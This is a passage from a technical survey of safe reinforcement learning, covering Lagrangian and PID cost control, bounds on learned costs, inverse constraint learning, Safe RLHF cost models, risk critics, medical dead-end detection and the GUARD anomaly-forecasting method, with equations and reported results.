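Stooke and colleagues explain the waves with control theory. The usual update makes λ a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The sum keeps growing until the cost is back within budget, and by then it is too large. Suppose training minimises a function f(x) of one parameter x, subject to g(x) = 0, where g is the violation. If x and λ change continuously, with dots for rates of change and primes for slopes, then

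$$\dot x = -f'(x) - \lambda g'(x), \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\, g(x)$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x + \big(f'' + \lambda g''\big)\,\dot x + \alpha\, g\, g' = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with the term in brackets acting as friction. If that term is small, x swings back and forth for a long time. Adding β times the current violation to λ increases the friction by β(g′)², which is never negative.

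Their method adds this proportional term and a derivative term, which makes λ the output of a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D\, \partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running sum of past excesses, floored at zero, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation, and the derivative term can respond to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. The integral term is still needed to remove small, persistent violations.

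Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where the hardest tasks use a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot in most environments. In a task where the four-legged robot had to reach buttons, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200. A much larger integral gain also removed the oscillations, but λ swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. In a separate experiment, they rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match that of the reward. Training then went almost identically when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1 or 10, which would normally require new settings.

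*Saute RL* (2022) did not find the same advantage, even after considerable tuning. The table gives its reported costs per run during training for a simulated car driving to a goal.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

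PID control had a lower average cost than the ordinary Lagrangian method but a higher 99th-percentile cost. *Saute RL* introduces the last method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. This method is designed to meet the limit in almost every run, which is stricter than limiting the average. It performed about the same on the driving task.

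Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, object that constrained training of this kind gives no formal guarantee that the finished policy is safe, however low its average cost in tests. Their method allows only actions from which a learned backup policy can still reach a region that they have proved safe. It achieved 100% safety in simulated lane-keeping and in stunt flying with a drone with a ten-dimensional state. But the proof requires known equations of motion and an explicit definition of the safe states, and engineers often turn to a detector because they lack such a definition.

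### What a budget is worth when the cost is learned

Suppose c is the true cost and ĉ is the learned cost. An identity in the appendix of Achiam and colleagues' paper, applied to the cost, turns the discounted total into an average per step:

$$J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\big[c(s,a)\big]$$

Here d^π is the distribution of states that the policy visits, with earlier visits counting for more. The same identity holds for ĉ. Subtracting one from the other gives

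$$\big|J_c(\pi) - J_{\hat c}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\big[\,|c(s,a) - \hat c(s,a)|\,\big]$$

With γ = 0.99 and an average error of 0.01, the gap can be as large as 1. A budget of one dangerous step in 100 also corresponds to a discounted total of 1. A policy that exactly meets this budget under the learned cost could therefore be twice as dangerous as permitted. To keep the possible excess to a tenth of the budget, the average error must be at most 0.001.

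The error in this bound is an average over the states that the policy visits, not over the detector's training data. Suppose a learned cost is correct in the ordinary mode but always zero in the hot mode, where the true danger is 2.3% per step. If the machine's logs contain the hot mode on 1% of steps, the average error on the logs is only 0.00023, which would imply a gap of at most 0.023. But constrained training would produce a policy that always runs hot, since the hot mode earns more reward and its learned cost is zero. The average error over that policy's states is 0.023, and the gap is 2.3, more than twice the budget.

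More generally, if each state-action pair occurs at most w times as often under the policy as in the data, the average error under the policy is at most w times the average error on the data. In this example, w is 100. If the policy reaches states that are not in the data, no finite w exists, and a test on the data cannot limit the error under the policy.

The direction of the error matters too. Only underestimates can let the true cost exceed the budget:

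$$J_c(\pi) \le J_{\hat c}(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\big[\max(0,\; c(s,a) - \hat c(s,a))\big]$$

The machine's temperature detector measures overheating very inaccurately, but it flags every reading above 70 °C. A policy that meets a budget for flags therefore meets the same budget for overheating, and the detector's errors only reduce its reward. If a designer knew that a detector underestimated the cost by e per step on average, subtracting e/(1−γ) from the budget would compensate. With e = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1, this would leave a budget of zero. Estimating e also requires examples of real harm in the states the new policy visits, and the designer cannot collect those examples before running the policy.

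*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) limits the long-run average cost per step instead of the discounted total, and connects errors in its predictive model to a bound on that average. Using an average removes the factor of 1/(1−γ) but does not make a learned cost more trustworthy, because an error of 0.01 per step is still as large as a budget of 0.01 per step.

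### Inferring constraints from safe behaviour

A detector trained only on normal operation flags any state that the operators avoided. Inverse constraint learning also uses the reward. If experts avoided a state that would have given a high reward, that state is probably forbidden, but avoiding a low-reward state is no evidence of danger.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that the reward R(ξ) of every possible run ξ is known and that experts usually, but not always, choose runs with a high reward. The probability of a run is then proportional to e^R(ξ), provided that it breaks no constraint. For a set of forbidden states and actions F and a set D of N demonstrations, the likelihood is

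$$P(D \mid F) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(F)}, \qquad Z(F) = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } F} e^{R(\xi)}$$

If any demonstration breaks the constraint, the likelihood is zero. The demonstrations' rewards do not depend on F, so the best constraint makes Z(F) as small as possible without excluding a demonstration. It does this by ruling out the runs that experts would have been most likely to choose without the constraint.

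Suppose experts can cross a small grid by three routes. The route through the centre cell takes two moves, the one through the north cell takes three, and the one through the south cell takes four. Each move costs 1. All three recorded experts went through the north cell.

| Forbidden cells | Probability of the north route | Likelihood of the three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.015 |
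| South | 27% | 0.019 |
| Centre | 73% | 0.39 |
| Centre and south | 100% | 1 |

Forbidding the centre cell makes the demonstrations about 27 times as likely, because the experts passed up a shorter route through it. Forbidding the south cell barely changes the likelihood, since they had little reason to go there. Yet forbidding both cells gives the highest likelihood.

This happens because adding a constraint lowers the likelihood only if it excludes a demonstration. Scobee and Sastry note that, if any combination of constraints is allowed, the best fit forbids every state and action that the experts did not use. An anomaly detector with a very strict threshold does roughly the same. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy that subtracts a penalty α from the log-likelihood for each forbidden item. In the grid example, the method forbids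 both cells if α is below 0.94, only the centre cell if α is between 0.94 and 3.28, and neither if α is higher. The designer cannot determine the right α from the demonstrations.

Several constraints can also fit equally well. If a shortcut passes through three cells in a row, forbidding any one of them rules out the same runs. A policy with the same start and goal would behave correctly under any of the three constraints, but a policy with a different goal might enter the cell that is actually dangerous.

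Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most probability, and stops when the fit barely improves. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, it found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, a move that would have been rare even if allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, it fitted the data well but produced many false constraints. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden.

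Unlike an anomaly score, this approach would not count the rarity of shutdowns on the factory machine against them, because a shutdown earns nothing and operators seeking reward would rarely choose it anyway. But if the operators never thought of trying the cool mode, which is safe and earns 1.5, the method would treat its absence from the demonstrations as evidence that it is banned. The inference depends on experts who know their options and try to maximise the reward. It also depends on demonstrations that contain no violations, because a single run that violates the true constraint gives that constraint a likelihood of zero.

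### Learning constraints with neural networks

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to robots with continuous states. They train a network ζ that outputs a number near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. The direction of each update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert runs}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy runs}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta\big]$$

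The first term makes the network more permissive on expert trajectories, and the second makes it stricter on the current policy's trajectories. The algorithm alternates between using a Lagrangian method to train a policy under the current constraint and updating the constraint. A small additional term favours outputs near 1, so that the constraint is no stricter than necessary.

In one test, two simulated robots could run backwards more easily than forwards, but going too far back was forbidden. Policies trained with the learned constraint performed as well as the experts, as did those trained with a variant of a well-known imitation method. Anwar and colleagues then reused the constraints for two other robots, one with disabled legs and one with a different task. Only the constraint from their method led to expert-level performance. The constraints from the imitation method and from a simple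 classifier of expert and non-expert runs produced no violations, but the resulting policies earned less reward than policies trained without any constraint, which suggests that these constraints forbade too much.

Their method needs a simulator, because the policy has to enter forbidden states before the network can learn to forbid them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this with a method called CF-KKT. It works in four steps:

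1. Fit a model of the system's behaviour to the safe demonstrations.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, change the expert's actions slightly and predict the result with the model.
3. Keep the changed versions with a higher predicted return than the original. If the expert was optimal and the predictions are right, each of them must break a constraint somewhere.
4. Train a network to give these versions a high cost and the demonstrations a low one.

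The training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe a constrained optimum. They imply that if an expert would have gained reward by moving slightly in some direction, a constraint rules out that move.

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from logs but needs examples of possibly unsafe behaviour. On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. Robots that planned routes with CF-KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of their steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's maps. Robots that planned with the true map still spent up to 6% of their steps there, because their controller cut across corners.

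On five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%. A four-legged robot, for example, had 2.8 violating steps per 1,000 instead of 87.5, but earned about 10% less reward. CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of worse behaviour. The improvements depend on a known reward and on a model that remains accurate slightly away from the demonstrations, both of which Zhang and colleagues mention as limitations.

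In an easier problem, the form of the constraint was known and only the position of a boundary had to be estimated. For one robot with a boundary at −3, a related method estimated −2.98 from a single demonstration. For another robot with the same boundary, it estimated −2.05, which is not dangerous but would wrongly forbid a strip almost one unit wide. ICSDICE estimated −3.99 for this second robot. This error is about the same size but is dangerous, because it would have allowed the robot almost one unit into the forbidden area.

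More varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a single constraint to explain expert behaviour on several tasks. This helps because a cell that is unattractive on the way to one goal may lie on the shortest route to another. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraints that experts share from their individual preferences, so that one expert's preference is not treated as a constraint on everyone. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses new start and goal positions to collect demonstrations where the constraint is most uncertain. A plant could use this approach only if its operators were willing to perform those demonstrations.

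### Safe RLHF: a cost learned from labelled harm

Examples of failure are easy to collect for language models, because people can read a harmful answer in a controlled setting without anyone acting on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a separate cost model for harm.

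Paid annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Let y₁ be the more harmful of two answers and y₂ the less harmful. The cost model C minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

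Here s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term trains the model to rank answers by harm. The other two terms place zero at the boundary between safe and harmful answers. A budget needs this reference point because a ranking shows only which answer is worse, not whether either is acceptable.

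Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead and adjust the multiplier λ by the Lagrangian method. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which meets a limit of zero.

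Alpaca-7B, a small language model, went through three rounds of training. Annotators judged that its share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% and that its answers also became more helpful. In a comparison judged by GPT-4 rather than people, seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 all balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well than the adjusted λ. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 also fell short.

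The cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which probably made the task harder. Before each round, they had annotators label answers from the current language model, then trained the cost model on these new labels. Unlike training a detector once on old plant records, this brings the training data closer to the policy's own behaviour, which is where the error in the bound on learned cost is measured.

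*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images as input. It updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, and estimates the current cost from a moving average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model meets its constraint, and requires the constraint to hold with high probability. This guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses.

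*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates each answer, without retraining the model.

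## Predicting future risk instead of scoring the present state

An accurate score for the present step can still come too late. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. At that distance its state looks normal, because cars on a motorway often travel at this speed with a 25-metre gap in front. If a detector flags the car only when the gap falls below 5 metres, the warning comes one second too late for braking to prevent the crash. Full braking at that point only reduces the impact speed to about 18 metres per second.

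In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for a simulated three-lane highway with a hand-written safety rule. The rule requires a minimum gap between vehicles, allowing for how fast the gap is closing. It does not account for what other drivers will do next, so they also trained a network on recorded driving to predict the next several states, and gave the policy a large negative reward whenever a predicted state broke the rule. The resulting policy had significantly fewer collisions than one trained with the rule alone, though it still had some. The method looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on the hand-written rule to decide which predicted states are dangerous.

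### The risk critic

A risk critic is a learned function that estimates the future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards:

$$Q_C^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a\Big]$$

Constrained training already uses estimates of future risk to update the policy. A separate critic can also provide these estimates while the agent is choosing an action, for any action the policy might propose, and engineers can reuse the critic on a new task.

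The critic does not need to watch whole runs. Separating the first cost from the rest of the sum gives the Bellman equation:

$$Q_C^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_C^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The risk now is the cost of this step plus the discounted risk at the next one. For each recorded step, training computes the right-hand side with the current critic and adjusts the critic so that the left-hand side matches. At first, only the last step before a crash gets a high estimate. Further updates spread high estimates to earlier steps, until the critic gives a high risk to staying at full speed 25 metres from the wall, without anyone having to label that state as dangerous.

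If c is zero in every record, however, a critic that always outputs zero satisfies the equation. A risk critic therefore needs either examples of failure or another signal in place of c, such as an anomaly score.

### What the discount does to a warning

A failure ends the run. If c is 1 on the step that causes the failure and 0 on all other steps, then with γ = 1 the critic's output is the probability of failure. With a smaller γ, the output also depends on how far away the failure is. The table shows the score of a failure that is guaranteed to happen on the tenth step, counting the present step as the first. The last column shows how many steps ahead a guaranteed failure can be and still score at least 0.2.

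| Discount γ | Score of a certain failure on the tenth step | Furthest failure that scores at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 3rd step |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 16th step |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 161st step |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |

At ten decisions per second, a car that does not slow down hits the wall 12 or 13 steps after passing its last safe braking point. With a warning threshold of 0.2, the warning comes about three steps before that point with γ = 0.9 and almost a second after it with γ = 0.5.

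The discount also makes the score ambiguous. A score of 0.39 can mean a certain failure on the tenth step or a 39% chance of failing immediately, which may call for different responses. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets the discounted value as the exact probability of a failure, or of no failure, before the run ends, if the run has a 1 − γ chance of ending harmlessly after each step. Under this interpretation, a discount of 0.9 corresponds to an average horizon of ten steps, and 0.5 to two.

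Setting γ to 1 does not always help. A machine with a 0.1% chance of failure per step will eventually fail if it runs forever, so its undiscounted risk is 1 whichever actions are chosen. With γ = 0.99 the score is about 0.09, so better and worse actions can get different scores.

Discounting makes distant failures look less serious. If the critic predicts success instead, discounting can make it too cautious, because distant goals look less likely to be reached. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the probability of reaching a goal without failing first, and reports that a correction factor greatly reduced this excess caution.

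*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a discounted value into a lower bound on the expected time to failure. Its critic is trained on a reward of 1 for each safe step and −1/(1−γ) at failure, so a run that fails after T steps has a return of (1 − 2γ^T)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 implies an expected time to failure of at least 69 steps, and a value of 50 implies at least 138. On CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, changing γ to 0.98 or 0.995 had no significant effect on reward or failures. These settings all have horizons of 50 steps or more, so the test provides little evidence about shorter ones.

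Predicting risk over a fixed horizon avoids mixing how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts the probability of staying safe for the next H steps. It learns from simulated runs with safe and unsafe labels, and training gives more weight to unsafe states that are close to a violation.

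### Early critics learned from failures

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced SQRL, which learns about danger in one setting and uses that knowledge in another. In the first phase, the agent practises where failures do no harm, such as in a simulator, and a signal marks each failed state. In the second, the agent learns a harder task while the critic rejects actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. (SQRL charges the cost in the failed state itself, one step later than in the table above, so a failure ten steps away scores 0.35 at γ = 0.9.)

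The critic's estimate depends on what the agent does next. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so even a careful step is often followed by a fall, and the critic learns that careful steps are dangerous. But the critic also needs some dangerous behaviour in its data to learn which actions are dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already restricts the agent's actions. They also favour actions just below the risk threshold, because these show most clearly where the boundary lies.

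Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulations. In the first, an agent with unsteady movements had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. It fell in about 1% of episodes while learning. It took the detour with a risk threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as a robot trained without the critic. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but they found it too cautious, and the unconstrained method performed the task better.

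Their safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exact and that the practice data cover every state and action in the new task. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, expect errors instead and try to make them fall on the safe side. Their training objective adds the following term to the usual Bellman error:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded actions}}\big[Q_C\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy's actions}}\big[Q_C\big]\Big)$$

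Minimising this term lowers the estimated risk of actions in the records and raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose. An action the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from the data alone. Offline methods apply the same pessimism to rewards, but the sign is reversed here because the critic estimates harm.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method needs no separate practice phase, only a signal that a failure has occurred, so the agent has to fail during training. In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking without falling, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred when the researchers set the permitted failure probability to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate at first.

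Their bound on the failure probability is less reassuring than the experiments. It contains the same excess term as the bound for CPO, minus a term for the critic's overestimation. With the values used earlier for CPO, the excess is 14, while a probability can't exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate the cost advantage by about 0.14 on average to cancel this excess.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared both critics with the correct answer on a problem much like the car and the wall, where the controller sets a moving object's acceleration. SQRL's critic found most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. The conservative critic overestimates risk only on average, so it can still underestimate the risk of a particular state. A controller that uses either critic to reject single actions, as a shield does,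 is subject to these errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a critic in this way to extend a shield with a short horizon to longer sequences of actions.

### Imagining the outcome of a plan

A critic compresses the whole future into one number. The alternative is to simulate the future with a learned model and count the predicted failures. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, do this in a method called CARL. They first train an ensemble of models in many varied simulations, for example with cars of different widths. The models' disagreement then reflects how much an unfamiliar car might differ from those in training. In the new environment, CARL samples many sequences of actions, predicts the results and chooses the sequence A with the highest

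$$R(A) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{H} P(s_i \text{ is catastrophic})$$

where R(A) is the predicted reward, H is the number of steps planned, and P is the share of models that predict a catastrophe at step i with more than a chosen probability. CARL carries out the first action and then plans again. The sum isn't itself a probability, since two steps with a 60% risk each add up to 1.2, but it ranks plans by expected trouble.

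This version needs labels for catastrophic states in the simulations. A second version needs only the reward and scores each plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards, so it can avoid a catastrophe only if the catastrophe lowers the reward. It did clearly worse than the version with labels on three of the four tasks. When a simulated running robot had a disabled front foot, the version with labels reached a reward of about 1,400 after ten episodes and had the fewest catastrophes of all the methods. The reward-only version reached 750, while the same planner without any caution reached roughly 1,200.

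Caution helped most when the new environment was very different from the training simulations. In the driving task, the training cars were at most half as wide as the widest test car, and only CARL with labels got that car round the corner, by driving slowly and turning wide. In familiar conditions, it earned slightly less reward than ordinary planning. With the longest poles on CartPole, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL mostly just delayed the failure.

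### Medical dead ends

Practice runs with harmless failures are impossible in intensive care, but hospitals have records of patients who died. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, use them to look for dead ends, states from which death is unavoidable whatever doctors do next. Their critic does not assume that treatment continues as in the records. It estimates the risk of death if every later treatment is the best one available:

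$$D(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c + \min_{a'} D(s',a')\big]$$

Here c is 1 if the patient dies at this step and 0 otherwise. There is no discount, because every stay ends in death or discharge. D is therefore the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, and it equals 1 for every treatment if and only if the patient has reached a dead end. By the method's rule, a policy should give a treatment with probability at most 1 − D. For example, if a treatment leads to a dead end 80% of the time, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time.

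Identifying dangerous treatments is a more modest aim than finding the best one, because a set of records may contain enough evidence that a treatment is dangerous even if it can't show which alternative is best. A second network estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery, as a check on the first.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, the hospital database also used to test Geometric Pessimism. Of 19,611 patients, 1,881 died. Because deaths were relatively rare, each training batch of 64 steps included two final steps from patients who died. As early as 48 hours before their records ended, the system raised its strictest flag for 2.7% of held-out patients who later died, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. In the last 24 hours, it flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive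 rate of 0.6%. Flags lasting more than eight hours distinguished the two groups better, appearing in 32.6% of patients who died and 0.5% of survivors.

The early flags indicate high risk more than they identify dead ends in the strict sense, where a patient is beyond help. If the 48-hour rates applied to all 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived in the held-out group, about eight flags would be for patients who died and five for survivors. Even the strictest flag requires an estimated risk of only 25%, and the system uses the median over the 25 possible treatments instead of the best one, to reduce the effect of extreme errors.

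It is equally hard to tell from records whether a treatment caused a patient's decline or doctors chose it because the patient was already declining. Fatemi and colleagues leave this question to later work. They had not tested the system at another hospital, and they warn against using it to withhold treatment.

### Forecasting unfamiliarity

All the methods so far learn from failures, or from low rewards that reveal them. An engineer with only normal-operation data can still forecast something useful, namely whether the system is heading for states that the data do not cover. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, fit a density model to the data and use its anomaly score A(s, a), the negative logarithm of the density. They then compute

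$$G(s,a) = \max\Big\{A(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(s',a')\Big\}$$

G is the worst anomaly score the system will meet from now on if it takes action a and then acts to keep that score as low as possible. Suppose a robot can turn left, where every later step scores 2, or right, where the next three steps score 1 and the fourth inevitably scores 30. A controller that minimizes only the immediate score turns right, even though G is 30 for that turn and 2 for the left one.

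Taking the maximum instead of the sum changes which runs count as risky. A run with 100 steps that score 1 each has a higher total but a much lower maximum than a run with one step that scores 50 and no other anomalies. The maximum suits cases where one excursion into unknown states is enough to make a controller fail.

Kang and colleagues prove that planning further ahead with the ordinary density score does not solve the problem. For any planning horizon, they construct a dataset on which a planner with perfect knowledge of the system still ends up in states that the data barely cover. By the time the end of the familiar path comes within the planner's horizon, no familiar action leads back. G has no such horizon, at least if it is exact and the system is deterministic. In practice, a network has to learn G from the data, and a discount again gives less weight to trouble in the distant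 future.

They tested G as a constraint on planning in three simulations: a hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. In all three, it gave higher rewards than limits on density or ensemble disagreement. The comparison used the best threshold for each method, which an engineer could find only by trying several on the real system. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, reached its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a very strict one.

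G requires no examples of failure, but it guarantees only that the agent stays in states similar to the recorded ones. Failures became rarer in these tests because most of the recorded states were not failures.

### GUARD: adding an anomaly forecast to the task reward

*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest recent evidence for forecasting an anomaly score. It starts with a robot policy that imitates demonstrations and leaves the policy's network unchanged. Such policies tend to fail when small errors take the robot into states missing from the demonstrations, where further errors are more likely. GUARD learns to predict this drift and adjusts the policy's actions before it happens.

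The anomaly score U comes from a detector fitted only to the demonstrations, with the flow-based score from FAIL-Detect. After each step, GUARD calculates the reward

$$\tilde r_t = -\frac{\log U(s_{t+1}) - \mu_U}{\sigma_U} + \frac{r_t^{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}$$

The task reward only indicates whether the robot is in a successful state. The means μ and standard deviations σ come from runs of the original policy and then stay fixed. A Q-function learns the discounted sum of this reward through a Bellman equation, so an action scores badly if it leads to unfamiliar states later, even if the next state looks normal.

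Gupta and colleagues point out that standardising both parts removes the need to tune a trade-off weight. However, standardising still sets the relative weight of the two parts, and this weight depends on how often the original policy succeeds. If 1% of its steps are successful, σ_task is about 0.1, so a successful step scores about 10 units more than an unsuccessful one. If half are successful, the difference is only 2 units.

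The original policy generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. GUARD changes each of these steps to

$$a_{k+\Delta} = a_k + \Delta\Big[v(a_k, k; s) + \lambda\, \nabla_{\hat a} L(s,\hat a)\Big]$$

Here k measures progress from noise to finished action, Δ is the step size, v is the direction in which the policy would move the action, and â is a prediction of the finished action. L is the average of five Q-functions minus half their standard deviation, so disagreement among them lowers L. The gradient of L points towards actions with a better predicted future. The researchers set λ so that, on average, the gradient moves the action as much as the policy does.

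The Q-functions train in two phases, first on 800 simulated episodes of the original policy and then on 3,600 more in which they steer that policy. As with SQRL, the second phase matters because the forecast has to describe the policy that will run. In one task, Gupta and colleagues found that the first phase alone was not enough and that most of the improvement came from the second. The detector needs no examples of failure, but the Q-functions learn from thousands of trial runs, many of which presumably fail, and from a signal that marks success.

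The main tests had a simulated robot hand perform four tasks: moving a ball, turning a pen, hammering a nail and opening a door. The table gives average success rates, with 100 test runs per task and three training runs. The last column gives the rates when random noise disturbed the robot's actions.

| What steers the policy | Normal conditions | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 41% |
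| The policy's own uncertainty | 60% | 40% |
| Predicted distance from the demonstrations | 64% | 47% |
| Q-function for the task reward alone | 66% | 50% |
| Immediate anomaly score | 72% | 52% |
| Predicted progress towards the desired outcome | 75% | 60% |
| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

The comparison with steering by the task reward alone is the most informative, because that version uses the same machinery and mainly lacks the anomaly term. Adding the term raised success by 30 percentage points. On the door task, steering by the task reward alone reduced success from 37% to 21%, while GUARD reached 95%. A reward given only on success seems to provide too little information to train the Q-function.

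The 24-point gap between GUARD and the immediate anomaly score is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the Q-function's ability to look ahead, but GUARD also had 4,400 episodes of practice and a task reward, while the method that follows the immediate score learned only from the demonstrations. The comparison does not include a Q-function for the anomaly score alone, which would have separated these effects.

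GUARD was not better on every measure. When noise disturbed the pen task, GUARD succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 62% for the task reward alone. When noise disturbed the ball task, GUARD had the highest success rate, 79%, but its successful runs had an average anomaly score of 62, compared with 25 for those of the unsteered policy. The anomaly scores varied a lot between repetitions, but success in the ball task evidently did not require staying close to the demonstrations.

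### The choice of anomaly score

Gupta and colleagues also trained GUARD with five different anomaly scores on the door task.

| Anomaly score | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Flow-based density score | 95% |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 91% |
| Reconstruction error | 90% |
| Random network distillation | 89% |
| Prediction error of a dynamics model | 61% |

Four of the five scores work about equally well, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular detector. The exception is prediction error, although detectors of that kind did best in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues. That benchmark contained faults such as a sticking actuator, which show up as a wrong prediction. GUARD needs a score that measures how far a state is from the demonstrations, and contact between fingers and an object is hard to predict even when everything is normal. Gupta and colleagues give a similar explanation,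 that prediction error can't distinguish an inaccurate model from a real anomaly. Even this score did much better than the task reward alone, although all these figures come from a single task.

### Two improvements and a failure on a real hand

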